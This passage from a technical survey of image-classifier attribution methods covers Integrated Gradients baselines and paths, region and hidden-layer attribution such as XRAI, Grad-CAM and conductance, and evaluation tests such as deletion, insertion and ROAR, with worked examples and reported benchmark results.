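Kavak and Wachinger find two faults in the published description. The sampling procedure centres its images on the photograph but doesn't guarantee that the path ends there. The printed algorithm also averages the gradients without multiplying them by the change in each pixel. For the one-pixel classifier F(x) = x, a baseline of 0 and an image of 0.5, the score should be 0.5, but the algorithm returns 1. The resulting method resembles SmoothGrad more than a path integral. There is no official code,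 and Kavak and Wachinger did not run the method, so their objections apply to the formula and don't show that the maps are poor.

Kim, Lee and Choi published another diffusion method, Diffusion Integrated Gradients (DiffIG), in 2026. It generates many stick-breaking paths in an autoencoder's codes and averages their attribution maps. Its main attraction is that a user can steer the paths towards a chosen goal. One such goal is a high insertion score minus deletion score, as estimated by a network trained to predict this difference. Kim, Lee and Choi also use this difference to test the method.

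Steering the path toward realistic images seems to contribute little. According to Kavak and Wachinger's reading of the DiffIG results, switching the steering off reduced the score from 0.639 to 0.633 on pets with VGG-16, and without it the method kept 96 to 99 percent of its best score across six combinations of dataset and network. Adding paths helped much more. Using only the path that best met the goal did worse than averaging, which suggests most of the benefit comes from averaging over random paths.

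### Transport-based paths

A flow model learns a velocity for every image at every moment, and these velocities carry noise images along smooth curves to realistic ones. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, by Zhang and colleagues, asks which flow an attribution method should use. Its answer comes from optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. Among all flows from noise to photographs, it chooses the one with the smallest kinetic action,

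$$\int_0^1 \mathbb E\,\lVert v_t(x_t)\rVert^2\,dt ,$$

where v_t is the velocity at time t. In practice, the method trains an approximate flow and runs it backwards from the photograph to recover a noise image. That noise image is the baseline, and the curve between the two is the path.

The best argument for this approach is that the flow determines the path, while the classifier affects only the gradients along it. Because the path is chosen without the classifier, it can't be adjusted to avoid evidence that the classifier uses, as Guided IG's path can. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, once the path is fixed, the usual path integral is the only rule that satisfies their axioms. One axiom lets a pixel's score depend on the classifier only through the rate at which that pixel contributes along the path.

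Zhang and colleagues report that retraining the flow on its own pairs of noise and images made the maps more consistent between training runs. The maps were spatially coherent, and their deletion scores were competitive with those of other path methods. They don't claim that transport paths are better in general.

### Why optimal transport gives straight lines

The ideal version of this method turns out to have no curves. Write a path as a straight line plus a bend ξ, which is zero at both ends:

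$$\gamma(t)=(1-t)\,x'+t\,x+\xi_t .$$

Its contribution to the kinetic action is then

$$\int_0^1\lVert x-x'+\dot\xi_t\rVert^2\,dt=\lVert x-x'\rVert^2+\int_0^1\lVert\dot\xi_t\rVert^2\,dt ,$$

because the cross term integrates to zero. Any bend adds to the cost, so the cheapest path between two images is straight.

Optimal transport still requires pairing each baseline with a photograph. Suppose images have one pixel, the baselines are 0 and 0.2, and the photographs are 0.5 and 1. Pairing them in order gives a total squared distance of 0.5² + 0.8² = 0.89, while the other pairing gives 1² + 0.3² = 1.09. The optimal flow uses the pairing with the smaller total and moves each baseline directly to its photograph.

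Kavak and Wachinger prove that exact optimal transport with squared distance always reduces to IG from a paired baseline, and Zhang and colleagues note the same reduction. A learned flow only approximates optimal transport, so its paths bend, but the theory gives no reason to think the bends improve the attribution map. A low kinetic action isn't evidence of a good map either, because moving unevenly along a straight line raises the action without changing any pixel's score.

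### Separating the baseline from the bend

The same formula describes almost any path method by its baseline and the bend in its path. The bend can only shift credit between pixels. Choosing a baseline means choosing a pool of images and a way to pair them with photographs. Replacing a straight line from a black image with a generative path changes the pool, the pairing and the bend at once.

Kavak and Wachinger changed them one at a time. They used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, 1,480 of pets and 1,020 of flowers, with two classifiers for each dataset: ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and PVT-v2-B2, a vision transformer. They compared 15 attribution methods on nine metrics. Five of these measure faithfulness, three measure whether the map falls on the object, and one measures class sensitivity. The paths came from a flow model called PixelDiT and from a diffusion model by OpenAI.

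The flower photographs have no marked objects, so each comparison below involves 6 metrics in six settings and 3 metrics in four, for a total of 48 tests. A tie means the test detected no significant difference, which doesn't prove that the two options are equally good.

| Comparison | Generative model | First wins | Ties | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straightened path against learned path | Diffusion | 33 | 12 | 3 |
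| | Flow | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Shuffled baselines against own baselines, straight lines | Diffusion | 17 | 28 | 3 |
| | Flow | 16 | 28 | 4 |
| One random noise baseline against learned path | Diffusion | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| | Flow | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| 16 noise baselines against 16 paths from one | None | 40 | 7 | 1 |

The first comparison was between the learned path and a straight line with the same endpoints. Straightening the diffusion model's paths clearly helped. For the flow model, the learned path won slightly more tests than it lost. It won all six tests of monotonicity correlation, which checks whether groups of pixels with higher scores have larger effects on the prediction, but lost all six tests of class sensitivity. The bends in the flow model's paths therefore affect the results but don't consistently improve them.

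The second comparison kept the lines straight but used noise recovered from a different photograph as each photograph's baseline. Deletion scores improved in all 12 combinations of dataset, classifier and generative model, whereas the maps should have become worse if a specially matched baseline mattered. Noise recovered from a photograph may still carry traces of it, which would leave less change to attribute along the path, but the experiment doesn't test this.

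The third comparison used no generative model. Each baseline value was drawn from a standard normal distribution and clipped to the pixel range of −1 to 1, which turns about a sixth of the values black and a sixth white. A straight line from a single such image matched or beat both generative models in most tests. It lost only to the flow model, in five tests, four of which measured monotonicity correlation.

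### Expected Gaussian IG

A single noise baseline still gives a score of zero to any pixel value it matches, and it matches about one in six fully black values. Expected Gaussian IG reduces this problem by averaging IG over several independent noise baselines. The last comparison in the table tested 16 such baselines against 16 stick-breaking paths that all began at the same noise image. Both methods used the same number of gradients. The next table gives averages over all the settings.

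| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Top pixel on object | Similarity between classes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Diffusion path | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.753 | 0.613 |
| Flow path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.792 | 0.585 |
| One noise baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.806 | 0.527 |
| One noise baseline, 16 paths | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.843 | 0.545 |
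| 16 noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.851 | 0.400 |

The last column compares the map for the correct class with the map for another class chosen at random, so a high value means the map hardly depends on the class being explained.

Expected Gaussian IG ranked first among the 15 methods on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two, but it used 16 times as many gradients as IG. One noise baseline, which takes about as much compute as IG, accounts for roughly four fifths of the improvement in the deletion score but only about two fifths of the improvement in insertion and class sensitivity.

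Kavak and Wachinger's conclusion that path design is overrated is too strong for the deletion score, where averaging over 16 paths produced about three quarters of the gain from averaging over 16 baselines. The conclusion fits the class sensitivity results better, since the 16 paths did slightly worse than a single straight line, while the 16 baselines did much better. It also fits the correlation between the summed scores of random sets of pixels and the effect of removing them, which was 0.074 for one noise baseline, 0.078 with 16 paths and 0.207 with 16 baselines.

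The advantage over Expected Gradients, which averages over training images, is less clear. When each method had a nominal budget of 100 steps, a single noise baseline had the better average on six metrics, while Expected Gradients did better on three, including insertion and class sensitivity.

### Does the grey filler favour noise baselines?

The deletion and insertion tests replaced missing pixels with the average colour of the training images. Kavak and Wachinger chose this filler so that it would differ from IG's black baseline. But it is close to the average of the noise baseline, which is mid-grey, or 0 on their scale. For ImageNet, the filler's red, green and blue values are about −0.03, −0.09 and −0.19.

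This may favour noise baselines. In a linear classifier, for example, replacing input i, which has weight w_i, with a filler of value g lowers the class score by w_i(x_i − g). Expected Gaussian IG gives that input a score of w_ix_i, while IG with a black baseline gives it w_i(x_i + 1). Since g is close to 0, the noise-baseline map almost matches what the test measures. The black-baseline map instead gives the drop in class score if the pixel turned black.

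This is an inference from the test's design, and Kavak and Wachinger did not measure the effect with other fillers. It applies mainly to the comparison with black-baseline IG. The generative models also start from noise centred near mid-grey, so the filler gives the random noise baseline little advantage over them.

The tests of localization and class sensitivity don't involve a filler, and noise baselines improved the results on both. With 16 baselines, the highest-scored pixel fell on the object 85 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for IG. The improvement in class sensitivity is stronger evidence than the improvement in localization, because some methods whose maps barely change with the class also localize well.

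### What the ablations leave untested

Kavak and Wachinger did not test Manifold IG or MA-GIG, and they say the autoencoder methods remain an open question. This matters because diffusion and flow paths don't stay among realistic photographs. A flow model learns from mixtures of noise and photographs, and the images along its paths have, as a group, the same distribution as those mixtures. A straight line from random noise to a photograph also consists of such mixtures. Comparing flow paths with these straight lines therefore tests whether a learned curve helps, but not whether realistic images help.

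The results still weaken the original case for realistic paths. Paths through photographs covered in static, which are far from realistic, gave better maps than IG's usual path through darkened photographs, so being off-distribution can't be the whole problem with a black baseline.

MA-GIG's consistent lead over Guided IG is the best remaining evidence that realistic paths help. But Kim and colleagues did not compare it with Expected Gradients or with a straight line from noise, so changing the baseline might work as well without an autoencoder. Testing this would require running MA-GIG and a straight-line path from the same set of baselines. Separating the effect of realism from that of smoothness would also require a decoder that changes neighbouring pixels together without producing realistic images.

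For now, a straight line from several noise baselines is the better default. It needs no generative model, and it preserves linearity.

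## Should credit go to regions or internal features instead of pixels?

A better baseline or path still leaves one score per pixel, and the pixel may be the wrong unit. Objects and textures fill regions of an image, and a convolutional network detects them with feature maps whose values each depend on many pixels. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) endorse the view that pixels are the wrong level of abstraction for people reading an explanation. Scoring regions with IG requires no new theory, because a region's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. Scoring internal features is a bigger change, because the map then explains only part of the network.

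### Region scores are sums of pixel scores

Divide the photograph into regions R₁, …, R_m that don't overlap, and let t_r be the fraction of the way that region r has moved from the baseline to the photograph. The class score is then a function of m numbers:

$$G(t_1,\dots,t_m)=F\Big(x'+\sum_r t_r\,(x-x')_{R_r}\Big),$$

where the subscript R_r keeps the changes inside region r and sets the others to zero. On IG's straight line, every t_r equals α. Applying IG to G and using the chain rule gives

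$$\mathrm{IG}_r(G)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial G}{\partial t_r}\,d\alpha=\int_0^1\sum_{i\in R_r}(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha=\sum_{i\in R_r}\mathrm{IG}_i(F).$$

When all the pixels move together, a region's score is the sum of its pixels' scores, however we draw the regions. But Guided IG moves pixels with small gradients first, so moving whole regions instead would change its path and could change the regions' scores.

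Grouping pixels into regions reduces speckle. If the noise were independent across pixels, averaging over a 400-pixel region would shrink it by a factor of 20. But grouping can't correct how credit is divided between regions, so a black region still scores zero when the baseline is black.

The Shapley value, which switches inputs on one at a time and averages each input's effect on the output over all orders, behaves differently. Suppose F = x₁x₂x₃ and all three pixels go from 0 to 1. The first two show a fireboat's hull, and the third shows its water jets.

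| Method | Hull and jets, pixels scored separately | Hull and jets, hull scored as one region |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Shapley value | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Once the hull is a single region, the Shapley value splits the credit equally between the hull and the jets, because both are equally necessary. IG still gives the hull twice as much credit as the jets, because the hull contains two of the three pixels. That makes IG consistent, but someone who thinks of the boat as two parts may prefer the equal split.

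*Less is More* (2025) searches for a small set of important regions without using gradients, and notes that the attribution depends on how the image is divided. With IG, the division affects only how the scores are summarized.

### How XRAI builds regions

XRAI, the region method of Kapishnikov and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Segment the photograph six times, with settings that produce regions of different sizes, and discard segments of fewer than 20 pixels.
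2. Widen each segment by 5 pixels, so that it includes both sides of the edges around it.
3. Compute IG from a black and a white baseline.
4. Start with an empty mask. For each segment, average the IG scores of the pixels not yet in the mask, and add the segment with the highest average.
5. Repeat until the mask covers the photograph or no segments are left. The order in which segments enter is the ranking.

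With six segmentations, the result depends less on any one of them. An object can also enter in several pieces. In one photograph of a leopard, the face entered before the body.

Kapishnikov and colleagues argue for scoring regions using a function of two pixels that peaks at one combination of brightnesses and has random lower values elsewhere. At the peak, a small change to either pixel sharply lowers the function's value, yet IG sometimes gives one of them a score of zero. They point out that the sum of the two scores is reliable, but this is because the two pixels are the whole image, so completeness gives the same sum on every path. In a photograph, a region's total score can depend on the path if the region interacts with its surroundings.

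Their example of a cat beside a dog is more convincing. Adding the cat to an empty image raises the probability of "cat" from about 0 to 1, and adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6. Both animals have pixels with positive and negative scores, but the scores sum to a positive number over the cat and a negative one over the dog. XRAI therefore ranks the cat first, whereas a map of absolute values would highlight both.

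### When regions help

In the Guided IG paper, Kapishnikov and colleagues measured how well XRAI agreed with areas that people had marked. Their measure was the probability that a pixel inside the marked area scores higher than one outside it. The table shows this probability before and after XRAI grouped the pixels.

| Pixel map | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images, ResNet | Retina images |
|---|---|---|---|
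| IG, black | 0.655 → 0.765 | 0.557 → 0.631 | 0.833 → 0.793 |
| IG, black and white | 0.667 → 0.820 | 0.572 → 0.697 | 0.824 → 0.810 |
| IG, two random baselines | 0.689 → 0.843 | 0.600 → 0.747 | 0.791 → 0.793 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors, black | 0.696 → 0.819 | 0.624 → 0.719 | 0.863 → 0.831 |

Grouping pixels into regions helped on ordinary photographs in every row of the table. On the retina images it lowered the score in three of four rows, and Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that sparser maps may suit these images better. The signs of eye disease can be very small. If a 5 × 5 pixel lesion has its own segment, widening the segment by 5 pixels on each side increases its area from 25 pixels to 225. If the added pixels score zero, the segment's average score falls to a ninth.

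Some of the gains on photographs don't reflect better information about the classifier. Segments tend to follow the outlines of objects, and so do the areas people mark, so grouping can improve agreement even if the classifier ignores the outlines. XRAI also did well in a test that starts from a blurred photograph and sharpens the highest-ranked areas first. With an Inception network, it scored 0.720, while IG scored 0.601 using the same two baselines. But the test measures progress by the size of the compressed image file, which Kapishnikov and colleagues chose over a pixel count partly because counting pixels would penalize connected regions.

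Regions can also hide detail. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) uses XRAI to explain predictions about which parts of a phone screen look tappable, and warns that summarizing by region may leave out things that pixel-level IG would show. A highlighted region is one that affects the prediction, so text beside a button can score highly when the model is judging the button, even if the text itself isn't tappable.

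The best choice of regions depends on the purpose. To locate shortcuts, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks the regions in each image, and can take those regions from an anatomical atlas. Each region then covers the same anatomy in every image, so the ranks can be compared across a dataset. *SWAG* instead uses the attribution map to draw regions whose boundaries separate high scores from low ones. This avoids diluting a small lesion's scores with those of its surroundings, but it could gather noisy high scores into a region that looks important.

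### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM gives credit to the network's internal feature maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually apply it to the last convolutional layer, which they expect to offer the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail. If A^k is feature map k, with Z positions, the method averages the gradient over the positions to get one weight per map, then adds up the weighted maps:

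$$w_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad M_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_kA^k_{ij}\Big).$$

For VGG-16, the result is a 14 × 14 grid of values, enlarged to the size of the photograph so that each value covers about 16 × 16 pixels. The map is smooth and usually changes with the class, but it can't show fine detail. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the map locates a cat but doesn't show why the network calls it a "tiger cat". To bring out the stripes, they multiply the map by a finer one based on pixel gradients.

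Enlarging the grid assumes that each position in a deep feature map still corresponds to the same place in the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues say that convolutional features naturally retain spatial information, but a value in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 can depend on an area of 196 × 196 pixels, about 150 times the area it colours in the final map.

The assumption can fail completely. Suppose a network shifts all its feature maps a few positions to the right and then averages each map over all positions. Apart from effects at the border, the shift doesn't change the class score, but it moves the Grad-CAM map away from the object, while a pixel-level IG map stays where it was. Trained networks probably don't shift features this much, since the pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually have the most influence, but Grad-CAM includes no check for such shifts.

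Grad-CAM's agreement with marked areas also varies widely. In tests by Kapishnikov and colleagues, Grad-CAM scored 0.761 on ImageNet with Inception and 0.837 on retina images, but only 0.474 on Open Images, worse than random scores.

### Integrated Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses the gradient at the photograph, so saturation can make its maps misleading. *Integrated Grad-CAM* (Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues, 2021) instead averages similar maps along the straight line from a black image to the photograph. At each step, it multiplies the gradients by the difference between the current feature map and the feature map for the black image.

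The averaging doesn't make the scores complete. Suppose F = A, where A is a single feature value that equals α as α rises from 0 to 1. The gradient is always 1 and the difference from the baseline is α, so the method gives a score of ∫α dα = 1/2, although F rises by 1. A path integral would multiply the gradient by the change in A during each step, which gives 1.

Integrated Grad-CAM improved slightly on Grad-CAM. On the Pascal VOC photographs, the share of the map that fell on the object rose from 55.4 to 55.9 percent for VGG-16 and from 60.1 to 60.4 percent for ResNet-50. When only the top 15 percent of pixels remained visible, the average drop in confidence on ResNet-50 was 34.5 percent, compared with 35.8 for Grad-CAM. With 20 steps, Integrated Grad-CAM took 54.8 milliseconds per image, while Grad-CAM took 11.3.

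The method has little to correct in a standard ResNet-50. After the last convolutional layer, the network only averages each feature map and takes a weighted sum of the averages, so the gradient of the logit with respect to those maps is the same at every step along the path.

### IG at a hidden layer

A proper path integral inside the network starts from the pixel scores. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden unit as the amount of IG credit that flows through it. If h_j is the unit's activation, the chain rule splits each pixel's gradient into contributions from the units in the layer, and conductance collects the part that passes through unit j:

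$$\mathrm{Cond}_j=\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplify this. Since x_i − x′_i is the rate at which pixel i changes along the line, the sum over pixels is just the rate at which h_j changes:

$$\mathrm{Cond}_j=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{dh_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

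Hidden units can be scored with the ordinary path formula by putting them in place of pixels. As the pixels move in a straight line, the activations generally follow a curve. The scores in a layer sum to F(x) − F(x′) if no connection bypasses the layer.

Hidden-layer scores can reveal an interaction that pixel scores don't show. Suppose two networks both have the hidden units a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). One outputs b, which is positive only if both pixels are above 0. The other outputs a − b, which reaches 1 if either pixel is fully bright.

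| Class score | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Unit a | Unit b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b: both needed | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| a − b: either suffices | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | −1 |

The unit scores differ even though the pixel maps are identical. The negative score for b shows that the second pixel adds nothing once the first is bright. But we can interpret the score this way only if we know what the units detect. Another network could also compute the same function with different units, so hidden-layer scores are not implementation invariant.

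Completeness also doesn't guarantee that the scores predict what happens when we remove only some of the units. Shrikumar and colleagues tested this on a handwritten-digit network by resetting the 10 percent of units whose activations differed most from the baseline. In the second convolutional layer, the average error in the predicted change was 255.5 for hidden-layer IG, 255.3 for the gradient at the photograph multiplied by the change in activation, and 145.7 for DeepLIFT with its default rules. They caution that IG and the simple gradient may not perform equally elsewhere.

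### Comparing methods at the same layer

Grad-CAM maps usually look cleaner than IG maps, but Grad-CAM explains only the last part of the network, while IG explains all of it. Rao, Böhle and Schiele argued in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) that this makes the usual comparison unfair. They treated the early layers as preprocessing and applied each method to the rest of the network. They extended the work to more networks in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023).

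The tests use grids of four photographs, each of which the network classifies with at least 99 percent confidence when shown alone. A method's score is the share of positive credit that falls on the photograph of the class being explained, so a uniform map scores 0.25. In the standard grid test, the network processes the whole grid, so credit on another photograph can be correct. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, one dog's fur may raise the network's score for the other breed.

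A stricter test, DiFull, removes this doubt because the network processes each photograph separately and gives each its own output, so the other three can't affect the score. Two opposite corners contain photographs of the same class, which catches methods that highlight the class wherever it appears.

On the standard grids, pixel-level IG placed almost as much positive credit outside the correct photograph as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, IG located the photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. Across seven networks, IG improved steadily in deeper layers, while Grad-CAM did poorly except in layers near the end of the network.

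For many of these networks, simple algebra explains the agreement. If the network averages its last feature maps and then takes a weighted sum with weights v_k, the gradient is v_k/Z at every position. IG from zero activations gives position (i, j) a score of

$$\frac1Z\sum_k v_kA^k_{ij},$$

which is the Grad-CAM score before the ReLU. The grid test counts only positive credit, so the ReLU makes no difference either. VGG networks have further nonlinear layers before the output, so the agreement there is a real experimental finding.

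In DiFull, IG gives no credit to disconnected photographs, because their gradients are zero, but Grad-CAM does give credit to the disconnected photograph of the same class, because it averages gradients across positions. Suppose a feature map has two positions, both with activation 1, and F depends only on the first. The gradients are 1 and 0, so Grad-CAM's averaged weight is 1/2 and both positions score 1/2. IG gives them 1 and 0. Layer-CAM also avoids the problem, because it skips the averaging.

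Rao and colleagues also found that blurring the pixel-level IG map made it much better at locating the right photograph. On VGG19, the map with the widest blur beat last-layer Grad-CAM while still explaining the whole network. Blurring also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores for individual grids from 0.3 to 0.78. Each value in a blurred map is a weighted sum of nearby pixel scores, so these results support the idea behind XRAI without relying on segments that follow object outlines. However, blurring leaks some credit across the borders between photographs.

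These results weaken the case for attributing to a deep layer just to get a cleaner map. If a rough location is enough, summing or blurring pixel scores can provide it without assuming that a deep feature's position matches the same position in the image.

### Channels and concepts

Some questions are more about what the network detects than where it is in the image. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, apply IG at hidden layers of a ResNet-50 for 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they add up the scores over all positions to get one number per channel, or feature map. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active components, to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together.

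They tested the groups by removing channels from the network. Removing 2 percent of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely tied to "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Groups based on IG scores required removing fewer channels than groups based on activations alone. This test is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking map because it measures the effect of changing the network.

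Summing a channel's contributions over positions can hide its role, however. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, and the two cancel in the sum. The groups also use only positive contributions, so they leave out channels that count against a class.

OPTIMUS-Prime, the method of Hoarau and colleagues, looks for a set of channels that guarantees the prediction. It requires every channel value z_q to lie between 0 and 1 and the final layer to be linear. Let Δ_q be the weight of channel q for the predicted class minus its weight for a rival, and δ the corresponding difference in biases. If we fix the channels in a set S and let the others take any allowed values, the smallest possible lead over the rival is

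$$\delta+\sum_{q\in S}z_q\Delta_q+\sum_{q\notin S}\min(0,\Delta_q).$$

If this is positive for every rival, S is sufficient. For example, with δ = 0, weight differences of 3, 1 and −1, and a first channel value of 0.9, fixing that channel alone guarantees a lead of at least 2.7 − 1 = 1.7. The method starts with all the channels and removes them one at a time until it can remove no more. It then uses IG or DeepLIFT to map the remaining channels back to pixels.

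On a task with three classes (cats, dogs and birds), the minimal sets were still large, averaging 354 to 434 of the 512 channels, depending on the order of removal. One reason is that the guarantee must hold for every combination of channel values, including many that no photograph would produce. The guarantee applies to the channels, not the heatmap, so a photograph reduced to its highlighted pixels could still get a different prediction.

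## How are attribution maps scored, and do the scores agree?

Attribution maps can't be checked against a single correct answer, even with complete knowledge of the classifier. For example, if a class score is x₁x₂, pixel scores of (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1) are both legitimate ways to share the credit. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly. Most tests remove pixels and record how the prediction changes. Others compare the map with an outline of the object, or check whether the map changes when the class or the network's weights do.

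These tests often disagree, even about well-known methods. One reason is that removing pixels from a photograph causes damage beyond the loss of information, and that damage depends on where the pixels are.

### A small deletion curve

The deletion test covers pixels with a filler, such as black or an average colour, starting with the highest-scored, and records the class probability after each step. The deletion score is the area under this curve, so lower is better. The insertion test starts from an image of pure filler or a blurred copy and restores pixels in the same order, so a higher area is better. Kavak and Wachinger use 100 steps and replace all three colour values of a pixel at once.

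Suppose we divide the fireboat photograph into four patches: hull, jets, sea and sky. The probability of "fireboat" is 0.9 with the hull and jets visible, 0.5 with only the hull, 0.3 with only the jets, and 0.1 with neither. The sea and sky have no effect. The table compares three maps that rank the patches differently.

| Order of removal | None removed | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | All removed | Deletion | Insertion |
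|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, jets, sea, sky | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Jets, hull, sea, sky | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Sky, sea, jets, hull | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.25 |

The deletion score in the top row comes from the trapezoidal rule:

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{0.9}{2}+0.3+0.1+0.1+\tfrac{0.1}{2}\right)=0.25 .$$

Many papers subtract deletion from insertion to get a single number, which here gives 0.45, 0.35 and −0.45.

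Both tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so a map that gives the hull 51 percent of the credit and the jets 49 percent scores the same as one that gives them 99 and 1.

Insertion and deletion also differ when evidence is redundant, because deletion favours maps that rank every copy of the evidence highly, while one highly ranked copy is enough for insertion. Suppose the hull or the jets alone were enough for a probability of 0.9. A map that ranks the jets and hull at the top would get a deletion score of 0.40, while a map that puts the sky between them would get 0.60. Both would get an insertion score of 0.80, because the probability reaches 0.9 as soon as the jets appear.

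### Scattered holes do more damage

A photograph with a tenth of its pixels painted grey is unlike the images in ImageNet. If the class probability falls, the painted-over pixels may have mattered to the prediction, or the classifier may handle such images badly.

The damage depends heavily on how the removed pixels are arranged. If we remove 10 percent of the pixels in a 224 × 224 photograph at random, the probability that a 3 × 3 filter window loses none is 0.9⁹, or 39 percent, so 61 percent of windows lose at least one. If we instead remove a single 71 × 71 square, which is also 10 percent of the image, only about 11 percent of windows lose any pixels. Scattered removal therefore disturbs the early layers almost everywhere, whichever pixels the classifier relies on.

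Muzellec and colleagues tested this with maps that contain no information. They made each clustered map by placing a smooth blob at a random position, and each scattered map by spreading the blob's pixels over the whole image. They scored 1,000 maps of each kind and compared them with real gradient maps. The last column gives μFidelity, a correlation score.

| Map | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion − deletion | μFidelity |
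|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random, scattered | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |
| Random, clustered | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |

Judged by deletion alone, the scattered random maps are almost as good as the real gradient. Insertion separates them much better.

Insertion minus deletion is biased, although Muzellec and colleagues see no apparent bias in it. The two kinds of random map differ by 0.059, nearly as much as the 0.07 that FORGrad's filter added to IG's score on ResNet-50. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* defends the subtraction as a way to cancel biases from modifying the image, but it doesn't cancel this one, because the arrangement of holes shifts deletion by 0.067 and insertion by only 0.008. The bias favours scattered maps, so it probably didn't cause FORGrad's gains, which came from making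 maps smoother.

### A correlation that random maps can pass

Correlation tests remove many random sets of pixels and calculate how strongly the sum of each set's scores correlates with the resulting fall in the prediction. Unlike deletion, these tests can take the size of the scores into account.

μFidelity is a test of this kind, and it gave scattered random maps 0.310, not far below the real gradient's 0.390. This is the evidence behind Muzellec and colleagues' view that the measure favours fine detail.

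One possible cause is variation in the size of the random sets. Suppose an image has four patches, and removing them lowers the class score by 3, 1, 0 and 0. We remove each patch independently with a probability of one half. A map that gives every patch the same score says nothing about which patch matters, but larger sets have larger total scores and usually cause larger drops. The correlation is

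$$\frac{3+1+0+0}{\sqrt4\,\sqrt{3^2+1^2}}=0.63 .$$

A map that puts all its credit on one randomly chosen patch gets 0.32 on average. A map with finely scattered scores behaves like the even map, because every patch contains about the same amount of credit. A map whose credit forms a blob behaves more like the single-patch map.

Sets of equal size would remove this advantage, because the even map would give every set the same total. Kavak and Wachinger use equal sets in their version, faithfulness correlation, which removes 7,526 of the 150,528 input values (about 5 percent) at a time and repeats this 100 times. Their uninformative control methods scored almost exactly zero.

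They also report two measures that sort the input values by score, divide them into 48 groups of 3,136, and correlate the groups' scores with the effects of changing their values. Monotonicity correlation compares the rankings, and faithfulness estimate is a linear correlation. In all six combinations of dataset and network, the gradient and its absolute value got identical results on both measures, so the signs of the scores seem to make no difference. If so, these measures can show that a region affects the prediction but not whether the map has the direction of that effect right.

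### The filler can pick the winner

A pixel's effect in a removal test depends on what replaces it, just as its IG score depends on the baseline. Suppose the class score is F = x₁ + 2x₂ and the image is (0.9, 0.6), so F = 2.1. The table compares IG from a black baseline with IG from a mid-grey baseline, and shows the class score after removing the pixel that each map ranks highest.

| Map | Pixel scores | Removed first | F with black filler | F with mid-grey filler |
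|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG from black | 0.9, 1.2 | Pixel 2 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| IG from mid-grey | 0.4, 0.2 | Pixel 1 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

Each map wins when the filler matches its own baseline, a simple case of the reversals that *Back to the Baseline* proves possible.

No filler is neutral for every method. Kavak and Wachinger's tests fill with the average colour, which is close to the centre of their own noise baseline. Using several fillers and reporting each result separately would show whether a method's lead depends on its baseline being close to the filler.

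### Retraining the classifier

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) proposed RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. The test works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every image in the dataset.
2. Replace the top-scored pixels in each image, for example the top 50 percent, with an average value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
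4. Measure its accuracy. A lower accuracy means the map found more of the information about the class.

Since the new network trains on images with holes, its accuracy doesn't fall just because the holes are unfamiliar. The test requires a new training run for every method and every proportion of removed pixels. *Spectral Integrated Gradients* runs it on CIFAR10, which has small images. When half the pixels were replaced according to its maps, accuracy fell to about 30 percent, lower than with any competing method.

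However, ROAR tests a map on a different network from the one that produced it. Suppose a classifier recognizes fireboats only by their jets, and its map correctly highlights the jets. If we remove the jets and train a new network, it can learn to use the hull instead and may reach the same accuracy. The map then scores poorly even though it was right about the original classifier. ROAR is better suited to finding where a dataset contains information than to finding which information a given network uses.

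The holes can also reveal the class. If a method removes every boat along its outline, the new network can learn to recognize boat-shaped holes. Accuracy then stays high, which lowers the method's score even though it found the whole object.

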